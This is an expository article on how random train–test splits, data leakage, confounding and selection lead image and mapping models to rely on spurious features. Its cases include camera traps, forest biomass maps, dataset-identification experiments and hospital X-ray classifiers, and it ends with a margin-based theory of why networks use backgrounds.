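Suppose a camera takes five frames of a bobcat, and a developer assigns each frame at random, with an 80% chance of the training set and a 20% chance of the test set. If one frame lands in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of the other four is in the training set. The network can learn to label those training frames "bobcat" by memorising details unrelated to bobcats, such as the shadow on a particular rock. The test frame has the same shadow, so the network labels it "bobcat" too, and the developer takes this as evidence that the network can recognise bobcats. At a new camera, the shadow is absent and the network has to recognise the animal itself.

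A network can benefit from recognising the camera even when no two frames are nearly identical. Beery and colleagues found that each location has its own mix of species. If 60% of the animals at one camera were opossums, a network that identified the camera by its background could answer "opossum" every time and be right 60% of the time there. A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same mix for each camera, so relying on the background, a spurious feature, also improves test accuracy.

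When frames from the same cameras and occasions are split at random, the training images are nearly the same as the test images, so the trained network is not independent of the test set. Its test score is a fair estimate only of accuracy on further frames from those cameras and occasions, which is rarely what the developer needs to know.

The remedy is a grouped split, which puts each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The developer must still decide what counts as a cluster, which depends on the intended use. Splitting by sequence of frames tests the network on new visits to familiar cameras, splitting by camera tests it on new cameras, and splitting by region tests it on new regions.

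### Forest maps

The choice of split also matters outside photography and for simpler models. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted above-ground forest biomass for each square kilometre of sampled land in central Africa. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with nine satellite measurements and 27 variables such as rainfall and elevation as inputs. The true values came from field inventories of 11.8 million trees. Neighbouring squares tend to have similar forest, and this correlation extends to about 120 km, so the data are clustered, though the clusters have no sharp boundaries.

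Ploton and colleagues first split the squares at random into ten parts, holding back each part in turn for testing. The squared correlation R² between predicted and measured values was 0.53, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. They then split the squares into 44 geographical blocks and held back whole blocks. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the error of 82 from always predicting the average.

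In another test, Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within a certain distance of the test square. R² was 0.50 without a gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. They had excluded test squares whose measurements fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions probably don't explain the drop.

They also trained a model on only latitude and longitude, and it did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and environmental measurements were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model was probably using them to infer a square's location and then predicting what the forest was like nearby, much as a network might recognise a camera and guess its most common animal. The random split hid this because nearly every test square had training squares close by.

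Published maps may have the same problem. A global map of soil nematodes, a kind of worm, had a reported R² of 0.86 with a random split. Ploton and colleagues got 0.8 from the same data using only the coordinates as inputs. The map may still be accurate near the sampling sites, but this result is a reason to doubt its predictions far from them and any conclusions about why nematodes live where they do.

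### Leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) treat dependence between samples as a form of leakage. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship does not exist in the population being studied, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

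Several of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage come from clusters of related samples. Duplicates, such as copied web pages, can appear in both the training and test sets. Samples can also be related without being identical. For example, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but they had put images of the same patients in both sets. Proteins from one family cause the same problem when the task is to predict what a protein does. Kapoor and Narayanan count this dependence as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence, so a random split of frames from ten camera traps would be acceptable if the claim covered only those ten cameras.

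Other types of leakage do not involve clusters. A test set may contain data from before the training period, or a model may use an input that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for blood pressure medicine when the task is to predict high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers in 17 fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 studies in total. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers in 30 fields, with 648 affected studies. These totals include all types of leakage, and they don't show how common it is, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for papers that had found errors. They describe their count as a lower bound.

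The proportion of affected studies varies widely between individual reviews on the list. Among those where the only error reported is dependence between training and test samples, one review found it in all 17 satellite-imaging studies it covered, another in 42 of 59 molecular biology studies, and a third in 18 of 122 neuroimaging studies.

Leakage can also change which method seems best. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four studies in which complex models had predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Errors in the studies included filling in missing values using the training and test data together. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four.

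### The camera-trap experiment

Beery and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid most of these errors. They used 57,868 images from 20 randomly selected locations in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes and a label for empty frames. Staying within one region kept the species much the same across locations, and using automatic cameras removed the influence of a photographer's choices.

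They set aside nine random locations for testing and one for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training. At the remaining ten, they used images from odd days for testing and images from even days for training, so the test at known locations was also a grouped split, with days as the groups. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and animals between the training and test images.

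They then trained Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, once on whole images and once on images cropped to a box around the animal. The table shows error rates as percentages, excluding empty frames. The last two columns compare the errors at new and known locations, with differences in percentage points calculated from the reported errors.

| Input and scoring | Known locations | New locations | Difference in points | Relative increase |
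|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, each frame | 19.06 | 41.04 | 22.0 | 115% |
| Whole image, most confident frame of a sequence | 17.70 | 34.53 | 16.8 | 95% |
| Whole image, any frame of a sequence right | 14.92 | 28.69 | 13.8 | 92% |
| Cropped animal, each frame | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animal, most confident frame of a sequence | 7.06 | 15.77 | 8.7 | 123% |
| Cropped animal, any frame of a sequence right | 5.52 | 12.06 | 6.5 | 118% |

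On whole images, the error more than doubled at new locations. The errors barely changed when Beery and colleagues included the empty frames, at 20.83% for locations seen in training and 41.08% for new ones. Using several frames reduced the error, but counting a sequence as correct if any frame is right is generous, because in practice nobody would know which frame to believe.

If anything, the comparison favours the new locations. Beery and colleagues saved a separate version of the network for each test, and they chose the version for new locations using images from the validation camera, which was not among the training cameras. A developer without labelled images from an extra camera couldn't choose a version this way.

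The test set is clustered too. If r = 0.1, the images from nine cameras carry at most as much information as 90 independent images. The error of 41.04% then has a standard error of about 5 points, so its decimals mean little. Treating every image as independent would give a standard error of only a few tenths of a point. Even with the larger standard error, a difference of 22 points is much too large to attribute to chance.

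More pictures from the same cameras made little difference. In a separate set of runs on cropped images of animals, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. This fits the formula, which gives a rise in effective sample size from only about 97 to 99 (again with r = 0.1). But going from two training locations to ten didn't help much either, although the formula would predict a larger gain. Beery and colleagues think the gap would narrow with far more than ten locations.

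They also estimate that the classifier needs 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at known ones. This factor of 20 is very rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points, with an average r² of 0.26.

### What the cropped images imply

Cropping lowered the error by 10.9 points at known locations and by 21.5 points at new ones, which halved the gap in points. The proportional reduction was slightly larger at known locations (57%) than at new ones (52%), so the relative gap grew. The remaining gap suggests that either the background did not cause all the extra errors at new locations or cropping did not remove it completely.

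Whether to compare the drops in error in percentage points or as proportions depends on what cropping does. If it mainly removes misleading scenery, the change in points is informative, and the background could explain up to about half of the original gap. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input and removes the need to locate it. That should prevent errors everywhere, and if it were the main effect, we would expect errors to fall by a similar proportion at both kinds of location. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Enlarging the whole images until the animals were as big as in the crops would have helped.

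A rectangular box around an animal also includes some background, such as ground and vegetation. The animals may look different from one camera to another, because some cameras use infrared and others a white flash, and their heights and angles vary. Two of the errors that Beery and colleagues show from new locations seem to have more to do with the animal than with the background. In one, the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82. In the other, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84.

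They considered whether different species at the new locations could explain the gap, but thought this unlikely because the overall mix of species was similar in both test sets. This is a reasonable argument against a change in the overall mix, but it doesn't rule out that the network had learned which animals frequent each training camera. That knowledge is useless at a new camera, even if the overall mix is the same.

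Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species did. Beery and colleagues trained two detectors, networks that draw a box around each animal, and measured their average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with correct boxes and falls with false ones. The scores fell from about 77 at known locations to about 71 at new ones. If the error is the shortfall from 100, it rose by 28 to 30%, compared with 115% for the classifier. When the detectors could use the most confident frame of a sequence, the error rose by about 5%. Running a detector first and classifying its crops is therefore sensible, though the 140% increase in the table suggests it won't close the gap between known and new locations.

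### Wildlife recognition since 2018

Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, noted that most researchers had tested their systems only at the cameras they trained on. They set a harder task, with training images from the Southwest and test images from 100 locations in Idaho. Their baseline network, which they also trained on photographs from a citizen-science website, got 27.6% right. Some of the Idaho animals, including moose and wolves, did not appear in the Southwestern images, so this figure reflects the effects of both new places and new species.

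*WildIng*, by Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), has the same difficulty on a larger scale. They trained models on cropped images from the Serengeti and tested them on the 2018 data from the American Southwest. Most of the models build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. Santamaria and colleagues highlight CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra trainable layers, which scored 84.77% on Serengeti images but 16.17% at the nine American test locations. The two continents have largely different animals, so backgrounds and lighting alone can't explain this drop.

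The paper's own model, WildIng, uses text as well as images. A second network writes a description of the animal in each picture, and WildIng compares both the picture and this description with ChatGPT's accounts of each species. The idea is that a description of an animal's appearance should change less from place to place than the pixels do. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four models. WildCLIP is other researchers' earlier adaptation of CLIP to camera traps. The "ten locations" supplied the 2018 training set, and the "nine locations" are the 2018 test locations.

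| Model | Trained in Africa: ten locations | Trained in Africa: nine locations | Trained at the ten locations: same ten | Trained at the ten locations: nine new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no wildlife training | 39.14 | 34.67 | – | – |
| CLIP with adapter | 27.45 | 16.17 | 79.45 | 69.10 |
| WildCLIP | 41.62 | 37.52 | 91.70 | 84.47 |
| WildIng | 50.06 | 39.96 | 84.10 | 75.80 |

The last two columns repeat the original comparison with newer models. WildCLIP's error rate is 8.3% at known locations and 15.5% at new ones, an increase of 87%. The 2018 network's error rates on its crops were 8.1% and 19.6%. WildCLIP therefore does about equally well at known locations and somewhat better at new ones, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The comparison is loose because Santamaria and colleagues used a detector to select and crop the images.

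The African results provide a check that the 2018 study lacked. The models in those runs had seen no wildlife training images from any of the 19 American locations, yet every model still did worse at the nine locations than at the ten. Those nine must be harder for some reason other than being new, such as worse lighting or a less favourable mix of animals, and part of the gap that Beery and colleagues measured may come from which cameras they happened to draw. Nobody can simply subtract this part, because it ranges from 3.5 to almost 12 points depending on the model.

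Training on a narrow set of images can also lower accuracy on other images. CLIP's accuracy at the nine locations fell from 34.67% to 16.17% after Santamaria and colleagues added the adapter and trained it on the Serengeti images. The species were the same in both tests, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. The adapter had probably learned patterns specific to African animals or African cameras, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

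The evidence that descriptions solve the problem is weak. WildIng was clearly the best of the African-trained models at the ten locations, but a variant of WildCLIP matched it at the nine others, scoring 40.17%. WildCLIP also beat WildIng at new cameras when both had trained on American images. In Santamaria and colleagues' comparisons, WildIng's Serengeti training, on 230,971 images, added less than one point at the nine locations. Long-CLIP, the version of CLIP that WildIng uses, scored 39.11% there with ChatGPT's descriptions and no camera-trap training. The models in the American comparison all use the same fairly small image network, and larger current models may do better at new cameras.

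## When the data are selected or confounded

Recognising a camera helps a network only if the camera predicts the species. That correlation does not depend on whether the samples are clustered or independent. If cows and grass are correlated in the distribution P, a million independent photographs will show the correlation more clearly than a thousand. Whether the correlation also holds where the model will be used depends on what produced it.

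### How a feature comes to predict a label

Causal graphs compactly describe where a correlation comes from. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Let Y be the label, such as pneumonia, and S a spurious feature, such as the style of lettering on an X-ray. Changing the lettering wouldn't give anyone pneumonia, so there is no arrow from S to Y, but the two can still be correlated.

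One possible reason is a common cause, or confounder, Z:

$$Y \leftarrow Z \rightarrow S$$

Suppose Z is the hospital. One hospital treats sicker patients than another and uses different lettering, so the lettering predicts pneumonia in their combined data. Within a hospital that uses only one style of lettering, it can't help predict which patients have pneumonia. The correlation breaks if the model is used at a hospital with the same lettering but healthier patients, or if either original hospital changes its equipment or the mix of patients it admits.

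*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) uses a simpler graph in which one property affects another and both affect the image. For example, grass attracts cows, and a photograph shows both. Deciding by coin toss where each cow stands removes the arrow from grass to cows without changing how the cows look. Statisticians call such a change an intervention. The evenly split test set of Waterbirds works much like one because its creators chose the backgrounds.

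Selection can produce a correlation even if Y and S are unrelated in the world. Both affect C, which is whether an example gets into the dataset:

$$Y \rightarrow C \leftarrow S$$

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and each stands on grass half the time and on sand the other half. A collector who wants typical pictures keeps every photograph of a cow on grass or a camel on sand, but only one in 19 of the others. The ground then matches the animal in 95% of the dataset, the same proportion as in the Waterbirds training set. The correlation disappears when the model receives photographs that nobody has selected, such as those from an automatic camera.

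People may also handle the classes differently. If H is the handling, the graph is

$$Y \rightarrow H \rightarrow S$$

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a hypothetical dataset in which the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs don't. This kind of correlation almost necessarily breaks in deployment, because nobody can process a new picture according to a label they don't know yet.

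Differences in labelling can have a similar effect. If one hospital records pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, and another only when the radiologist is sure, the recorded label will be correlated with the hospital even if the patients are equally ill. Relabelling both sets of images by the same rule would remove the correlation.

The survey calls correlations "world-induced" if they exist outside the dataset, as with waterbirds and water, and "sampling-induced" if data collection created them. The distinction is useful because a world-induced correlation may hold in many places where people use the model. But a table of labels and features can look the same in either case, so developers can't tell which kind they have without knowing how the data were collected.

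### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. It identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still improving as they added training data.

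Part of this is unsurprising, since some datasets consisted of whole scenes and others of single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test with only cars, cropped from five datasets. The classifier got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views of cars, while ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The average precision was 53.4 out of 100 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they didn't. Each dataset counts equally as a test set in both averages, so differences in difficulty between datasets can't explain the gap. They suggest several causes, including selection, photographers' habits and inconsistent labels. They also tested car and person detectors on negative examples, which don't show the target object.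 When these came from all six datasets rather than only the detector's own, performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets.

More than a decade later, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with much larger collections that were supposed to be more diverse. The main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (images from a crawl of the web). With a million training images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images without a time limit. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

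As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise which image belonged to which set if the sets were small, but their accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level. Classifying new images therefore requires a real difference between the sources. They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. Accuracy was lowest, at 62.8%, for a combination that included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same web crawl.

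It is less clear what the difference is. Liu and He tried to destroy technical traces, such as those left by image compression. Accuracy was still 75.1% with heavy noise and 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, so they concluded that such traces were not the main explanation.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common format leaves traces that noise doesn't remove. They trained three networks on the same task and showed them 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. When the textures had an original size of 100 × 100 pixels, which is common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, which is common in CC, they assigned 49 to 57% to CC.

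This is good evidence that the networks use resolution, but not that they use little else. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, still twice the level of guessing. (Shrinking also removes real detail, so not even the whole 15-point drop need come from resizing traces.)

They also grouped the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and found that the clusters matched the sources for only 47% of images. They infer that the datasets differ little in content, which seems too strong because clustering picks up the largest differences between images, perhaps those between people and landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference that separates the sources. A linear classifier trained on the same features predicted the correct source for 66.9% of images.

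For reliance on spurious features, it matters little whether sources differ in the content of their images or in the pixels. If a network can identify an image's source, then the sources have different distributions and the image contains enough information to tell them apart. This does not establish that a network trained for another task uses that information. For that to happen, the source must also predict the label of that task, and the network must learn to use it during training. In these experiments the source *was* the label, so training directly rewarded the networks for identifying it.

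Pretraining without labels doesn't remove information about an image's source either. Liu and He froze a network pretrained only on unlabelled ImageNet images and trained a single linear layer on top. The resulting classifier correctly identified the source of 76.2% of images from the three other datasets. Developers who build a classifier on a general-purpose network can therefore expect its features to carry traces of where an image came from.

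### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In medical data, the source often predicts the label. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

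Zech and colleagues trained a standard image network separately on NIH data, Mount Sinai data and both combined, keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same split. They used Indiana data only for testing. Each score below is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
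|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons by Zech and colleagues, the networks did significantly worse at an unfamiliar hospital than at a familiar one. The two exceptions were tests in Indiana of networks trained at a single hospital. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a small drop would have been hard to detect.

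The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, because pooling the two sets makes the task easier. Going by the prevalences, about 92% of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the images without pneumonia. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the image with pneumonia is therefore from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate and scored 0.861.

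The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the network became at reading X-rays. It did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. In Indiana it lost the part of its score that came from telling the two training hospitals apart, which wouldn't have helped a doctor at either one.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

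The same problem can arise within one hospital. Another network learned to tell whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours, which the team noticed only after inspecting the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner predicts the diagnosis even for a model used only in that hospital.

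The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated on images from the other hospital. Zech and colleagues plotted them against observed rates and measured the slope, which would be 1 for a calibrated model. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. Label shift may explain much of this, and it would distort the probabilities even of a network that used only the lungs.

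### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. The source then predicted the label almost perfectly, whereas the hospital predicted it fairly well in the Mount Sinai and NIH data. A network could therefore fit the COVID-19 training data by recognising the source and ignoring the lungs.

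DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems looked accurate in their original tests but failed at new hospitals. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, reported that the misleading features included text markers on the images and the patient's position. Position is less clearly misleading than text because very ill patients often can't stand up for an X-ray, so it may partly reflect how sick someone is.

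Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes several methods the team used to find these features. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The team also transformed images with a generative model and edited some by hand.

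CT scans may have had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one earlier study that had tested its model on an independent dataset. The model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on that dataset, but the drop alone doesn't show which features the model had used.

### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

Hospitals also differ in how many of their patients are hard to diagnose. Suppose a network bases its predictions only on the lungs and has an AUC of 0.95 for severe pneumonia and 0.75 for mild pneumonia. If 80% of the cases at its own hospital are severe, its AUC there is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. At a hospital where only 20% are severe, its AUC is 0.79, which is 12 points lower even though the network uses no spurious feature.

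The three hospitals in the pneumonia study had patients of different ages, averaging 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana images were of outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled as pneumonia more liberally, including when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effects of these differences.

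A model's scores can drop even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on another set, collected up to January 2022. Different patients, changes in the disease or new equipment might all have contributed.

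A simple check is to compare the imported network with one trained at the new hospital. The NIH network's AUC was 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Mount Sinai's own network scored 0.802 on the same images, 0.107 higher than the NIH network, so the images were not especially hard. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 at NIH, but it was only 0.033 below the local network's 0.750, so most of that loss may reflect harder images or noisier labels. The comparison is imperfect because a local network can use local shortcuts, such as the type of scanner, and because Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many pneumonia cases for training.

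### Tests that separate the explanations

A better test varies the correlation between hospital and pneumonia while keeping the hospitals the same. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the AUCs. The third column is calculated from the pneumonia rates.

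| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same mixture | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network scored as well on the Indiana patients as on its own mixture. As the rates diverged, its score on its own mixture rose and a gap opened. Every comparison used the same Indiana patients, so they can't explain why the gap grew.

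In the table, the score rose whether the pneumonia cases were concentrated at Mount Sinai or at NIH. If Mount Sinai's patients had simply looked sicker on X-rays, concentrating the cases there would have made the task easier, but concentrating them at NIH would have made it harder. The rise in both cases is consistent with a network that recognises the hospital and learns its pneumonia rate.

The evidence that this made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. The score there fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the most extreme case, but with 39 positive images, the 95% intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The published comparisons are also between each network's scores on the two test sets, and none compares the networks with each other on the Indiana images.

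Developers can't always choose their training patients, but they can edit images. If removing a text marker from an X-ray sharply lowers the predicted probability of COVID-19, the marker affected the prediction, because the patient's lungs and the severity of the illness are unchanged. An edit is therefore more convincing than a saliency map, which shows where the network is sensitive but not what it has detected there. An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged is less informative, because the network could still identify the hospital without the marker. The pneumonia study found traces of the hospital in most parts of the image.

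Another approach is to stop the network from using a suspected feature and see whether it does better on data from elsewhere. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier to be invariant to the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient front to back or back to front. Hospitals tend to use the front-to-back view for patients who can't stand, so the view is correlated with illness. The invariant classifier did better than a standard one on data from outside hospitals. This suggests that the standard classifier's loss of performance there came partly from relying on the view, not only from differences between patients.

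Testing at more hospitals is still worthwhile, but a good score there doesn't rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external data are not enough to show that a system relies on medically relevant signs. Some spurious features are common everywhere. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A network that detects drains could score well at any hospital that treats the condition but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. To find this error, developers would have to measure accuracy separately on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

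## Why training uses the background even when the object would suffice

Selection and confounding explain why a background predicts the label in a training set, but not why a network uses it when the animal's shape alone would be enough to classify every training image correctly. The proposed explanations apply to different kinds of data, and some require different remedies.

### When the core feature is noisy

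The simplest explanation is that the core feature doesn't identify the label perfectly, so the background can add information. Suppose a classifier receives one measurement of an animal's shape and one of the background. Both average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1 for shape and 2 for background. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so shape gets a weight of 1 and the background a weight of ¼. This classifier is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses shape alone. If the background's association with the label then reverses, its accuracy falls to 74.9%.

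This is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, and more data wouldn't prevent it. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that this explanation fails when the core feature is fully predictive. If the noise in the shape measurement had a standard deviation of 0.1, shape would get 400 times the weight of the background, which would then hardly ever change the answer. They argue that networks use spurious features even when the object determines the label, and give Waterbirds and CelebA as examples. (CelebA is a doubtful one, since poor lighting can leave hair colour unclear.)

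Nagarajan and colleagues therefore studied tasks that should be easy. The core feature, the object's shape, fully determines the label and has the same distribution in training and in use. The background is a separate input that takes only two values in training. Among examples with the same label, it is unrelated to the details of the shape.

Each restriction rules out another way to fail. For example, allowing only one background feature rules out failures in which many weak cues add up to a strong one. In one of their experiments, a second image channel contained pixels that each matched the label only 55% or 60% of the time. Even at 55%, a majority vote of 784 such pixels is right about 99.8% of the time. When every pixel contradicted the label in testing, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

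### Four points and the widest margin

The simplest of the easy tasks has four distinct examples. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A proportion p of the training examples show the animal on its usual background. A linear classifier multiplies shape by a weight w_inv and background by a weight w_sp, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive.

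The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here the margin is w_inv + w_sp for animals on their usual background and w_inv − w_sp for the others. The smallest weights that make both at least 1 are w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0, so this classifier ignores the background. This is true even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because common and rare examples must meet the same margin requirement.

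This also seems to imply that a classifier trained long enough with gradient descent should stop relying on the background. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, while the norm of the weights keeps growing.

With real images, the background can affect a classifier even when the object would suffice. Nagarajan and colleagues divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, computed 50,000 random features of each image, and added a background number correlated with the class. The classes were linearly separable without the background number. They then tested maximum-margin classifiers on images with the correlation reversed, and accuracy fell steadily as the correlation in the training set increased.

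### Geometric skew

All the cows in the four-point dataset have the same shape, so a weight that fits one of them fits them all, but real digits and animals vary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images a classifier had to fit with a margin of 1, the larger the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) had to be. The norms of Nagarajan and Kolter's networks had also grown with the number of images they fit.

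Let w_all be the smallest shape weights that give every training example a margin of 1, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority group alone. Suppose their norms are 10 and 2. A classifier that uses only shape then has a norm of 10.

A classifier that also uses the background can have a much smaller norm than one that uses only shape. A background weight of 1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 without using shape. It also contributes −1 to every minority example, so the shape weights must contribute 2 there, which takes a norm of 4. The total norm is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. (The shape weights must also not put majority examples on the wrong side, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that this requirement hardly changed the norm.) The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it can't be the one that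 uses only shape.

The same numbers also give a lower bound on the background weight, w_sp. Shape has to contribute a margin of at least 1 − w_sp to every example, which takes a norm of at least 10(1 − w_sp). That norm can't exceed 4.1, so w_sp is at least 0.59. Moving an animal from its usual background to the other one then lowers its margin by at least 1.18, which is enough to misclassify an animal whose margin was 1.

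Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the two norms a geometric skew. For easy tasks with backgrounds of +1 and −1, and leaving out terms that are small when the norms are large, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1$$

If fitting the minority group takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set, the lower bound approaches 1 and the classifier must rely heavily on the background. If the two norms are about equal, the upper bound approaches 0 and the classifier can hardly use the background. In the four-point dataset both norms are 1, so the upper bound is exactly 0.

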